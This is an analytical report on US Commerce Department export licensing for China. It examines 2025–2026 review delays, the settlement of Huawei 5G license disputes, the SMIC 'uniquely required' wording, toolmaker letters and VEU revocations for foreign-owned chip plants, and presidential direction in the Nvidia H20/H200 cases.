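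The shutdown surely slowed some cases. After an earlier shutdown, FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* predicted that BIS would need some time to return to its normal pace. But the 2025 shutdown came in the last quarter, so it can't have caused the delays companies reported in June or the 76-day average for the first half of the year.

Fewer applications would explain a smaller total, but they should have made each case quicker, other things being equal. They also can't account for the whole drop. Suppose BIS received and processed 40,000 applications in 2024. If applications then fell by 15 percent and processing by 25 percent, it would have received 34,000 in 2025 and finished 30,000, adding 4,000 to the backlog. This is only a rough check because both percentages come from anonymous sources, but it suggests that the two explanations from BIS's defenders don't rule out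 a backlog. The fall in applications may also partly result from delay. Several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales because licensing had become too unpredictable.

Critics also blame the loss of staff. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in Export Administration, the BIS unit that handles licensing and rulemaking, had left by April 2026. They included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and, according to some of Bloomberg's sources, at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

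This probably made difficult cases slower, but a simple shortage of people is a weaker explanation. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed about 174 applications for each of the unit's roughly 218 positions. Even if a fifth of the staff had left and BIS had replaced none of them, the number of applications per person in 2025 would be almost the same. The loss of experience may matter more than the number of people lost, since a new officer can't quickly learn to judge an advanced chipmaking tool. The workload was already heavy. GAO found that the number of positions in the unit barely changed from fiscal 2013 to 2024, while applications rose by half.

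The remaining explanation is that the administration wanted stricter reviews. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) repeated to a House committee the charge that BIS had rubber-stamped licenses under the previous administration. BIS reported that it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List from April to December 2025. That is consistent with a strict policy, but BIS didn't publish how many such applications it denied, returned or left pending. If it left most of them pending, it blocked those exports without having to give the reasons that applicants receive with a denial.

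### The evidence from 2026

CSIS surveyed companies between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Of the companies that answered the question, 56 percent reported an average review time of more than 180 days, and 22 percent reported an average of 90 days or less. The median was 210 days for the 20 companies that listed China as a primary market and 135 days for the seven that didn't.

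These numbers are far above BIS's 62-day average, but CSIS counted companies, while BIS counted applications, including thousands of routine ones. CSIS also distributed its survey through SIA and two other trade associations, and acknowledged that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The difference between exporters to China and the rest is plausible, since applications for China already took 77 days on average in fiscal 2022, but seven companies are too few to measure it well.

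A July 2026 survey of 31 respondents found delays that are harder to explain by ordinary review. Zheng (2026) reported the results for the US-China Business Council in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. Two-thirds of respondents had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. A majority said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before the current administration.

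Zheng treats a wait of more than three months as exceeding the 90-day limit, but it may not, because some days don't count toward the limit. A two-year wait is harder to defend this way. To stay within the limit, it would have to include more than 600 days of pre-license checks, unanswered questions and other excluded events, unless the case had gone to the president. The council's members want faster licenses, so they have a reason to emphasize the worst cases, but a company is unlikely to be wrong about whether it has waited more than a year.

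Thirty percent of respondents thought BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies. This suggests that companies mainly blame BIS, but the survey is weak evidence about which agency causes the delays, because companies deal mostly with BIS and rarely see what the others do.

In his July 2026 testimony, Kessler requested 370 more enforcement positions at BIS and 38 more for Export Administration. The 38 would be engineers and technical experts who support enforcement, partly by making "licensing determinations," which are findings on whether a suspected illegal shipment needed a license. The new staff therefore wouldn't necessarily speed up the review of applications.

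## How the Huawei license disputes were settled

When departments keep disagreeing about similar applications, they can agree on a written standard for what BIS should approve or deny and apply it to every pending case it covers. In January 2021, senior officials reportedly did this with about 150 disputed applications to supply Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. They agreed on which technologies were capable of 5G and within two weeks decided to deny nearly all of the applications.

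### Why the disputes multiplied

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, with a presumption of denial. In June, President Trump announced a deal with President Xi Jinping to relax the restrictions. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross then promised licenses "where there is no threat to U.S. national security," according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The departments already agreed on protecting national security but disagreed about which sales threatened it, so this standard couldn't settle their disputes. By November, Commerce had received about 290 requests and had begun to approve some and deny others, according to *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied* (Leonard and King, 2019).

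In August 2020, BIS extended the license requirement to many chips and other goods made abroad with US technology or tools. The requirement applied if the seller knew the goods would go into Huawei's products or that Huawei was a party to the deal. Kim, who chaired the OC at the time, wrote in her article for Bass, Berry & Sims that this brought tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign-made goods under US control and greatly increased the number of Huawei cases. Before the rule changes of 2019 and 2020, only a few cases about companies on the Entity List had reached the committees.

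License applications involving Chinese parties on the Entity List rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, according to BIS's 2024 paper. The 2021 total was about 28 percent of all applications for China. BIS attributes much of the increase to the addition of Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to the list.

The August rule, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), also changed the license review policy. BIS would review foreign-made items case by case if they could support telecommunications equipment "at only below the 5G level," such as 4G. Everything else kept the presumption of denial, as BIS confirms in an online answer to exporters. A laptop processor, for example, isn't telecommunications equipment, so on a literal reading it still faced a presumption of denial, however little it had to do with 5G. Press reports often made the policy sound more lenient than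 this, saying that 5G items would probably be denied and less sophisticated ones would get case-by-case review.

BIS made the policy harder to apply by describing it in different ways. The exception covers only foreign-made items, but BIS wrote in the same document that it intended "comparable regulatory treatment" for American ones. BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), updated that December, mentions the presumption of denial but no exception. In 2024, BIS called the Huawei policy "more complex" than a presumption of denial and said the departments reviewed applications case by case.

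The departments could also read the exception's wording differently. Suppose a Japanese company applies to sell Huawei a memory chip that works equally well in 4G and 5G phones. State could argue that the chip has no 5G functions and deserves case-by-case review. Defense could reply that the chip can support the production of 5G phones, so it isn't "only" for equipment below the 5G level. Defense's reading is closer to the text, but it would exclude almost any ordinary phone part. Until the departments choose a reading, they can have the same dispute over every memory chip of this kind.

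### The January 2021 meetings

By the start of January 2021, about 150 applications were stuck because the departments couldn't agree on them, according to Reuters' *Trump admin slams China's Huawei, halting shipments from Intel, others*. Reuters described what happened next:

1. Starting on January 4, senior officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy held about half a dozen meetings.
2. They developed detailed guidance on which technologies were capable of 5G.
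3. They applied the guidance to the disputed applications and decided to deny the vast majority.
4. They revoked eight existing licenses, from four companies, to make them consistent with the new denials.

By Friday, January 15, Commerce had begun sending companies notices that it intended to deny their applications. Biden took office the following Wednesday.

The account of the meetings comes from one anonymous person. A Semiconductor Industry Association email seen by Reuters independently supports the denials and at least one revocation. A March 2021 Reuters report, carried by NDTV, cited a Commerce document showing that the administration had decided in January to deny 116 applications worth $119 billion and approve four worth $20 million. That total of 120 is lower than the "roughly 150" in the first report, although the dollar totals match. The officials may have left some small applications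 undecided, or the first figure may have been a loose estimate.

Neither report quotes the guidance, so it is unclear how the officials defined "capable of 5G." Most of the denials were for memory, handsets and other devices, or network applications. Kioxia, a Japanese memory chip maker, lost at least one license, which suggests that the officials took a strict view of at least some memory chips, as Defense does in the hypothetical dispute above.

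Reuters doesn't say which committee was meeting, if any. The phrase "senior officials" suggests a level above the OC, and the ACEP seems most likely because the officials wrote guidance for a whole group of cases. They could also have met outside the formal committees. If the ACEP did meet, one department may have been outvoted on what counted as 5G and then had to accept more than a hundred denials.

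According to Reuters, the decisions came after pressure from Corey Stewart, a Trump appointee who wanted to push through hard-line China policies and whom Commerce had hired for two months at the end of the administration. Reuters doesn't report that Stewart attended the meetings or changed any department's position. His pressure could help explain why officials resolved the cases in the administration's last weeks, but it is a weaker explanation for why three other departments went along, since a Commerce appointee had no authority over them.

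Remote work may also have contributed to the backlog. Akin Gump's *Washington Internet Daily Quotes Kevin Wolf on Delay in Huawei Licensing Decisions* (2021) summarizes an article that blamed the pandemic for poor communication between agencies. The pandemic probably did slow them down, but disagreement was probably the main obstacle, since the officials cleared the disputed group in two weeks while the pandemic continued.

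### What the $120 billion measures

Reuters' source said that the disputed applications were worth $120 billion and that applications worth another $280 billion hadn't been processed. The Commerce document lists about 300 unprocessed applications worth $296 billion. Reuters' source thought these were now more likely to be denied too.

These sums are the exporters' own estimates for the usual four-year term of a license. They don't show how much Huawei had ordered, because exporters can apply without a purchase order. According to Reuters' source and industry experts, exporters typically estimate high.

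The two groups together total $400 billion, or about $100 billion a year over four years. Huawei's entire revenue in 2020 was $138 billion, according to *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies*, a study for the Congressional Research Service (Gallagher, 2022). Huawei could hardly have planned to spend almost three-quarters of its revenue on these goods alone. Some of the total may come from rival suppliers applying to fill the same order.

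Some of the goods would never have reached Huawei. BIS explained in 2024 that an American company needs a license to supply test equipment to a foreign factory if it knows the factory will use the equipment on products for Huawei. The equipment's value then counts toward the Huawei total, although the equipment stays in the factory. BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) also says that a listed company may be only an intermediary in a licensed sale.

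### The approvals that seemed to contradict the denials

In October 2021, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS figures that seemed inconsistent with officials' decision in January to deny 116 applications. Between November 9, 2020, and April 20, 2021, BIS approved 113 of 169 Huawei applications, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The approvals were worth $61 billion. BIS didn't approve the other 56, which is fewer than half the number that officials had decided to deny.

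BIS explained the figures by saying that they left out pending applications it was going to deny, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). This is plausible, but it means that most of the January denials still weren't final on April 20. Under the timetable Reuters gave, a denial would normally become final about 65 days after the notice, so a notice sent on January 15 would lead to a final denial by March 21. BIS must have sent many notices later or taken longer over the companies' replies.

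The two sets of figures also cover different kinds of case. The 116 denials came from a group of applications that the departments disagreed on, while the 113 approvals presumably included many that nobody opposed. BIS has said that the Huawei items it approved included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors. An approval rate for all Huawei applications therefore shows little about how the departments settled the disputed ones.

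### How the Biden administration narrowed the standard

The new administration kept the 5G test and applied it more strictly. In March 2021 it added conditions to existing licenses. One revised license, which Reuters saw, barred the use of items "with or in any 5G devices." Under that condition a supplier couldn't sell Huawei a battery for a 5G phone, although a battery has no 5G function. Another revised license barred military, 5G, critical infrastructure, enterprise data center, cloud and space uses.

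The new limits were again meant to make license terms consistent. Some companies had been free to ship parts that Huawei might put in 5G equipment, while others already faced tighter limits, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Imposes New 5G License Limits on Some Huawei Suppliers* (2021). William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce under Clinton, called the change partly "cleanup." The change hurt companies that had signed contracts under the old terms.

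Officials still approved some sales. In August 2021, Commerce licensed chips for video screens and sensors in cars. According to Gallagher, Commerce argued that these chips were less sophisticated than 5G-capable chips and posed less of a threat. It was using 5G as the standard of comparison even for goods that had little to do with phone networks.

By January 2023 the administration had changed its policy again and stopped approving licenses for most items, according to *U.S. stops granting export licenses for China's Huawei* (Freifeld, Alper and Nellis, 2023). One source said officials were denying licenses for 4G chips that they might have approved earlier. Another said officials were preparing a formal policy of denying licenses for items below the 5G level, including 4G, newer Wi-Fi, artificial intelligence and cloud computing.

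No such policy seems to have appeared. Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary who ran BIS, told Congress on February 28 that the Huawei policy was "under assessment." In a House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) letter the following week, McCaul asked when the assessment would end and complained that BIS seemed to deny few if any Huawei licenses. His complaint conflicts with what Reuters' sources said about 4G chips, and his evidence was older, mainly approvals from 2020 and 2021. In July 2024, BIS was still attributing many of its approvals to the policies of 2019 and 2020. So the departments appear to have tightened their decisions for years without changing the published standard, and exporters had to learn the standard actually applied from their own denials.

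### Intel's laptop license

In late 2020, Commerce gave Intel a license to sell laptop processors to Huawei. Intel was among the companies that received revocation notices in January 2021, but it kept this license. The most likely reason is that officials were screening for 5G, and laptop processors weren't the target. Reuters couldn't find out why Commerce had granted the license despite the presumption of denial.

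Intel's rival AMD applied in early 2021 to sell similar chips to Huawei but never got an answer, according to a source cited in *Intel survived bid to halt millions in sales to China's Huawei* (Alper, 2024). An internal AMD presentation showed that the company's share of Huawei laptop sales fell from 47.1 percent in 2020 to 9.3 percent in the first half of 2023, while Intel's rose from 52.9 to 90.7 percent. AMD estimated the difference in revenue at up to $512 million or more by early 2023. AMD was lobbying against Intel's license, so it had a reason to make the gap look large, but the data came from outside market researchers.

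In 2023, Commerce privately told companies that it would fix the discrepancy, according to Alper's sources. By late that year it had shelved its plans to revoke licenses, without giving a reason. Alper noted that Washington was then trying to repair relations with Beijing. That could explain the decision, but she cites no source saying so.

In April 2024, Huawei launched its first laptop with AI features, which used a new Intel processor. Republicans in Congress objected. On May 7, Commerce revoked Intel's license to sell to Huawei and Qualcomm's license to sell it older 4G phone chips, effective immediately. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) broke the news in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*. Both companies confirmed it in securities filings (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*).

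In early 2024, BIS revoked eight licenses, including those that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. These are separate from the eight of January 2021. The revocation changed less than it might have, because both companies' sales to Huawei were already likely to end. Intel's license was due to expire later in 2024, and sources had told Alper in March that a renewal was unlikely. Qualcomm already expected its chip sales to Huawei to end, as Hawkins and Wasson (2024) noted in *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked*.

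Commerce said only that it continually assesses how its controls protect security and foreign policy interests. The press reports don't mention what Defense, State or Energy wanted, or whether a committee met. It is therefore unclear whether the departments agreed on a new standard that covered laptop chips or whether Commerce gave way to Congress.

### Whether the standard ended the disputes

The January guidance clearly ended some disputes, since the departments resolved more than a hundred applications after disagreeing about them for months. A skeptic could argue that the guidance itself had little effect on the outcome, because the outgoing officials may have wanted to be tough on Huawei and written a test that gave the results they wanted. The split of 116 denials to four approvals fits that explanation.

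The administration approved $87 billion of Huawei licenses in 2019 and 2020 and later revoked only eight of them. This is some evidence that officials did not only want to cut Huawei off. If they had, they could have revoked far more, and Intel's laptop license would have been an obvious target. They may have run out of time, but it seems more likely that they checked the old licenses against the 5G test and left most of them in place.

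After the departments agreed on a test, part of the argument shifted to what "5G" meant. A test based on what an item can do doesn't settle how to treat memory chips and batteries, which work in any phone. Under the March 2021 condition, the answer depends on which device the item goes into. The departments can't check that from an application form, because it depends on what happens in Huawei's factories. The revised licenses therefore required Huawei or its customers to keep a parts control plan and show inventory records to the US government on request. Even with the condition settled, the departments can still disagree about whether to trust those records.

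Officials also couldn't clearly apply the 5G test to laptop processors, and it was little help by 2024, when the objection to Intel's sales was about AI.

Kim's account suggests that the disputes continued. In October 2021, nine months after the meetings, she wrote that it was still "very difficult to guess" how the committees would decide a number of Huawei cases. She wrote that some decisions had set precedents but that the committees had treated others as stand-alone cases. Where the committees did not treat earlier decisions as precedents, the standard could not settle later disputes.

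Numerical limits are easier to apply. One revised license limited certain items to a density of 6 gigabytes, which an engineer can check without knowing what Huawei plans to do with them. The departments would still have to agree on the number and revise it as ordinary phones needed more memory. BIS seems to have reached a similar view by 2024, when it called "clear lines based on technological capabilities" more durable than relying solely on case-by-case reviews and controls on particular companies.

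## Chipmaking tools for SMIC and for foreign-owned plants in China

A limit of 6 gigabytes works for a memory chip because the chip's capacity never changes. No single number describes a chipmaking tool that way, because a factory can use the same machine to help make older or more advanced chips.

### Why a tool is harder to judge than a chip

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a "node" in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and each machine performs one kind, such as laying down a thin film or etching a pattern into it. A machine that etches 28-nanometer chips can often etch 7-nanometer chips too. Reviewers know how fast an AI chip is when they assess it, but for a tool they have to predict what kind of chips the buyer will make with it.

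Reviewers also have to predict further ahead for tools than for chips. Newer AI chips overtake old ones within a few years, but a well-maintained etching machine can keep working long after the usual four-year license has expired. In that time the buyer can move it to a more advanced production line.

Foreign availability also complicates the decision, because American toolmakers such as Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA have strong rivals in Japan and the Netherlands. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made tools, with exemptions for some allies. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, South Korea and Singapore were subject to the license requirements unless they imposed equivalent controls, while Germany got an exemption that Washington could revoke. The effect of denying a license can therefore depend on negotiations with other governments,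 which the four departments can't settle while reviewing one application.

### SMIC and the words "uniquely required"

SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it makes chips that other companies have designed. BIS put it and ten related companies on the Entity List on December 18, 2020. The reasons BIS gave in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) were China's policy of "military-civil fusion" and evidence of SMIC's dealings with Chinese military companies. SMIC denies having military ties.

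From then on, exporters needed a license to send SMIC anything subject to the EAR. BIS would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to produce chips at 10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology, which prints the finest patterns, and would review everything else case by case. The same rule was stricter with most of the 66 other parties it added to the list, presuming denial of all items for 60 of them.

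BIS didn't define "uniquely required." The law firm Orrick tried to work out its meaning in *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021). The EAR already define "required" technology as the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a given level of performance. Orrick compared this to the engine of a car that can go 300 miles per hour. The engine is required for that speed even if the car can also go slower with it. To be *uniquely* required, the engine would have to work only at 300 miles per hour.

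Suppose an American company applies in early 2021 to sell SMIC an etching machine that works at both 28 and 7 nanometers. On Orrick's reading, the review goes as follows:

1. SMIC needs a machine of this kind to make 7-nanometer chips, so the machine may well be "required" for them.
2. The machine also works at 28 nanometers, so it isn't "uniquely" required for chips at 10 nanometers and below.
3. The presumption of denial doesn't apply, and the departments review the application case by case.
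4. If Defense wants a denial, it has to explain what is wrong with this particular sale.

The third step would have the same result even if SMIC openly planned to use the machine at 7 nanometers, because the phrase describes the item, not the buyer's plans. The departments could still deny the license, but they would not start from a presumption of denial. A machine would trigger that presumption only if it were useless for making older chips, and very few are. Even an EUV machine could print larger patterns, although nobody would buy one for that. This may be why BIS mentioned EUV by name.

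Exporters couldn't be sure that the government shared this reading. According to Orrick, a senior BIS official told industry representatives that an item usable both above and below 10 nanometers would get case-by-case review. But on another occasion the same official said that "uniquely required" items could also be usable at larger nodes. Under the second reading, BIS would presume denial for the etching machine. Orrick also warned that the other departments could reject applications for SMIC however BIS read the phrase.

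Kim, writing for Bass, Berry & Sims, found the results of SMIC cases as hard to predict as Huawei's. But the totals suggest that case-by-case review often led to approval. The BIS figures that House Republicans released in October 2021 showed about $100 billion of approvals for the two companies together, including about $40 billion for SMIC. As with Huawei, these are exporters' estimates, and they don't show how much of the total was for tools that could make advanced chips.

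### The 2021 dispute over the wording

In December 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Defense Department wanted to change SMIC's listing and that some Commerce officials were trying to block the change. A Reuters summary carried by The Hindu said officials might discuss the proposal that month. The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and the other outlets that covered the dispute repeated its report without corroborating it.

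Defense wanted the restriction to cover items "capable of" producing chips at 14 nanometers and smaller, according to Tech Wire Asia's *The US is looking to shut all doors for Chinese chip manufacturer* (2021). One of the Journal's sources said that exporters' reading had turned the old phrase into "language that means nothing." The proposal changed both the number and the words, and the words mattered much more. Assuming that Defense meant to keep the presumption of denial, the etching machine in the example would fare as follows:

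| Test | Review of a machine that works at 28 and 7 nanometers |
|---|---|
| "Uniquely required" at 10 nanometers and below | Case by case |
| "Uniquely required" at 14 nanometers and below | Case by case |
| "Capable of" 10 nanometers and below | Presumption of denial |
| "Capable of" 14 nanometers and below | Presumption of denial |

The Commerce officials objected that the change could harm US companies, according to Verdict. It probably would have, because if most tools work at many nodes, a "capable of" test would have applied a presumption of denial to much of what American companies sold to SMIC, including machines that SMIC really did want for 28-nanometer chips.

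Still, Defense had the better argument about the existing wording. BIS had said the presumption would keep "key enabling technology" from supporting China's military modernization, and it can't do that if the test lets through nearly every machine used at 7 nanometers. A license condition limiting the machine to older chips would be a weak substitute, because US officials can hardly check how the machine is used.

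Commerce could also block the new wording in the End-User Review Committee (ERC), which can modify an Entity List entry only by unanimous vote. Defense could have appealed to the ACEP and won with the votes of State and Energy, but there is no public record that it tried or of how those two departments would have voted.

### What the October 2022 rules settled

The chip controls of October 2022 largely bypassed the argument about wording. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it will help make chips at a Chinese plant that produces advanced ones. For logic chips, which do the computing, "advanced" means 16 or 14 nanometers and below, or a newer, non-flat transistor. The rule has separate thresholds for memory chips. BIS would presume denial of applications for Chinese-owned plants, and would review applications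 case by case for plants owned by companies from the United States and certain allied countries.

Defense therefore got a threshold close to the 14 nanometers it had wanted. But the new test depended mainly on what the plant makes, whereas both sides in 2021 had argued about what the machine can do. BIS would now presume denial if SMIC wanted the etching machine for a plant that makes 14-nanometer chips, but would still review the application case by case, under the policy in SMIC's listing, if the plant made only 28-nanometer chips.

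The rule looks like a compromise, because it restricted sales to advanced plants and preserved much of the trade with older ones. No released record shows whether the departments reached it by bargaining. It also applied to every chipmaker in China, so it settled more than the dispute about SMIC.

The controls didn't keep SMIC from making advanced chips. By April 2026 it was the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometer chips, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard. SMIC may have relied on machines it bought before October 2022, on later purchases for its older plants, or on foreign suppliers. The public evidence doesn't show which, and no public record links a 7-nanometer production line to a license that Defense opposed.

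### Letters about particular plants

Since 2022, a central question in many tool cases has been whether a plant is advanced. That can be hard to determine, as it is with Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, had been developing 7-nanometer chips at a Shanghai plant called Fab 6 since 2025, with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei backs. Huali planned to produce a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month by the end of 2026. Its website lists 28- and 22-nanometer technology for Fab 6, so a toolmaker that relied on the website would have thought it was supplying an older plant.

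In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters ordering several toolmakers to halt certain shipments to Fab 6 and to a second site, 8a, which was apparently still under construction. Reuters' two sources believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. Commerce declined to comment.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for specified exports. Sending a letter is much faster than writing a regulation. It also removes the uncertainty about the plant, because the company can't say it didn't know. Commerce had sent similar letters to the same three toolmakers in 2022, and those restrictions later became rules for the whole industry.

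A letter covers only the companies that receive it, so a competitor without one may be able to keep selling. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute, welcomed the Hua Hong letters but told Reuters they would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Reuters noted that Hua Hong might replace the American machines with machines from China or other countries.

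A letter creates a license requirement, but the ordinary review with the other departments begins only if a toolmaker then applies for a license. Reuters doesn't say whether Defense, State or Energy asked for the Hua Hong letters or saw them in advance.

Commerce can withdraw a letter quickly. In May 2025, it sent letters imposing license requirements on the chip-design software companies Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. BIS lifted those requirements on July 2, around the time of a US agreement with China to ease export curbs, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS rescinds is-informed letter restrictions for chip design, energy companies* (2025). An exporter that had applied for a license in early June would no longer have needed one, well before the 90-day limit for a decision.

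### The plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

Some of China's most advanced plants belong to companies from US allies and partners. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for other companies in Nanjing. Officials worry less that these owners will help the Chinese military, but their chipmaking tools are still in China.

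Washington at first exempted these plants from the 2022 controls. In October 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a more lasting arrangement through the validated end-user (VEU) program. Both companies already had VEU status, and BIS expanded the items they could receive without individual licenses to everything subject to the EAR except certain EUV equipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel was approved for a narrower list of items. The government never publicized TSMC's approval.

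In *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), BIS presented the 2023 change as a way to secure chip supply chains with South Korea. The State Department usually looks for that kind of foreign policy benefit. The ERC had to approve the change unanimously, so Defense must have agreed as well.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that the approvals for Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian plant would end on December 31. TSMC said its approval would end the same day. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS complained that no American-owned plant in China had such a privilege. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade their technology.

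BIS's case for equal treatment is reasonable, but the change could help Chinese toolmakers, whose machines could fill gaps in the plants' equipment supply, as Freifeld noted in *US Puts Up Barriers to Korean Chipmakers Manufacturing in China*. It might also help Micron, an American company that competes with the Korean companies in memory chips.

The regulation, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), only removes the three names from the list. It doesn't include the promise to license existing operations or the limit on upgrades, so a department could recommend approving an upgrade without contradicting the rule, although it would contradict a press release.

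BIS expected the removals to bring 1,000 more license applications a year, about a fifth of the roughly 4,800 applications involving China that it decided in an average year from fiscal 2018 to 2022. But the annual licenses that replaced VEU status reduced the need for so many applications. At the end of December 2025, the government gave Samsung and SK Hynix licenses covering all of 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, another Reuters report. TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant that lets suppliers ship controlled items "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (quoted in Cao (2025), *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*). Day to day, these licenses work much like VEU status, but they limit quantities and expire after a year.

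### How yearly licenses shift influence

The expiry date matters because it changes what happens when the departments can't agree.

| | VEU approval | Yearly license |
|---|---|---|
| To grant it | All ERC members must agree | The Operating Committee's chair can approve despite objections |
| If nobody acts | It continues | It ends |
| To stop it | A majority must vote to remove it | The government only has to withhold a new license |
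| Limits on quantity | Not a standard feature | Reviewers can seek new ones every year |

Defense gives up its veto over the original approval, but it can now recommend denial or a lower quantity every year. Energy can do the same. Under the VEU system, if Defense had changed its mind about Samsung's plant in 2024, it would have needed two other departments to help remove the approval. State loses some influence if it wants to protect relations with South Korea, because it has to win the argument again every year instead of relying on an approval that continues by default.

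Under the rules, one department still can't block the license by objecting, but it might interrupt supply. Suppose BIS registers an application for the next year's license on October 15, and Defense objects and appeals at every level. The case could take the full 90 days and reach the president on January 13, almost two weeks after the old license expired. The company could avoid this gap by applying earlier, if it knew what it would need.

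Commerce probably gains the most, because it runs the licensing process. Its leaders can now let a license lapse by not acting on the next one, whereas before they would have needed votes in the ERC. This assumes that the yearly licenses go through the ordinary review. The companies' statements and the press reports don't identify the departments that reviewed the 2026 licenses or what they recommended.

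### The dispute over upgrades and expansion

BIS has promised to license operations but not upgrades, and the two are often hard to tell apart inside a chip plant. When a machine wears out, the replacement is often a newer model that can do more. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, August 2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing their spending on equipment through 2027 and upgrading existing lines in China for NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. In October, Samsung told Reuters that it was modernizing its plants in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant.

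This appears to conflict with BIS's August 2025 announcement. BIS may be counting some improvements as part of normal operation, or the companies may be buying the better machines from suppliers that don't need a US license. The reports don't break down the spending by supplier, so either could be right.

SK Hynix's plan for Dalian was a clearer test, because the company wanted American tools to fill empty factory space there. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, argued that the extra production would help pay for a $45 billion pair of memory plants in Marcy, New York. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report citing anonymous sources. Lutnick and Kessler seemed eager to get the New York investment at the first meeting. But in late October, Kessler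 said the US didn't want to let more American tools into China to upgrade or expand plants.

Kessler's position matched the policy BIS had announced, so Solidigm was in effect asking for an exception. But Commerce never formally denied the license, according to the same report. Solidigm was drafting several versions of its applications with Commerce's help. If BIS hadn't yet registered an application, the 90-day period hadn't begun, and Defense, State and Energy had no referral to make a recommendation on. The reports don't mention a position from any of those three departments.

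Solidigm also needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on investment in China, and the Treasury reportedly said it would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would go forward "without a green light from the White House." Commerce was also negotiating a separate license for the equipment the Dalian plant would need to keep running in 2027. The company therefore had a reason not to press too hard for permission to expand, since it needed the same officials' permission to keep operating.

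In early December, Solidigm dropped the New York project. The licenses for the Dalian expansion still hadn't come through on December 4, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. The licensing delay was probably an important cause, since the project depended on the approval. But Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) cites a source who said a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed, so an approval might not have saved the project.

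## Nvidia's H20 and H200: review after the president has decided

Solidigm's plan stalled without clear support from the White House. Nvidia had that support for its H200 chip from December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that the company could sell the chip to approved customers in China. But BIS then had to process Nvidia's license applications, and two months later the State Department was still pressing for stricter terms.

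### The president's two roles

A president can decide a single disputed license on appeal, or set a policy for a whole group of sales before the departments review any of them. Press reports sometimes confuse the two. In December 2025, for example, a Reuters report in The Standard said that under the regulations "the final decision rests with Trump."

Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the current text of Part 750, a license case reaches the president only if a department appeals a decision of the Export Administration Review Board (EARB). The mistaken belief that the president has the final decision on every license may come from the 90-day limit, by which unresolved cases must go to the president.

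President Clinton relied on the Constitution and an emergency powers law when he created the review procedure in *Executive Order 12981* (1995). A president can use similar authority, which doesn't come from Part 750, to tell Commerce to change its license review policy.

| | Appeal to the president | Direction by the president |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A letter from the head of a department that lost at the EARB | The president's own decision |
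| What it covers | One disputed application | Any number of present and future applications |
| When it happens | After the departments have argued the case at three levels | At any time, even before a company applies |
| What BIS does next | Issues or denies the license | Changes its rules or its handling of cases, then reviews each application |

Nobody has reported that a dispute over the H20 or the H200 reached Trump on appeal. He influenced both cases by direction.

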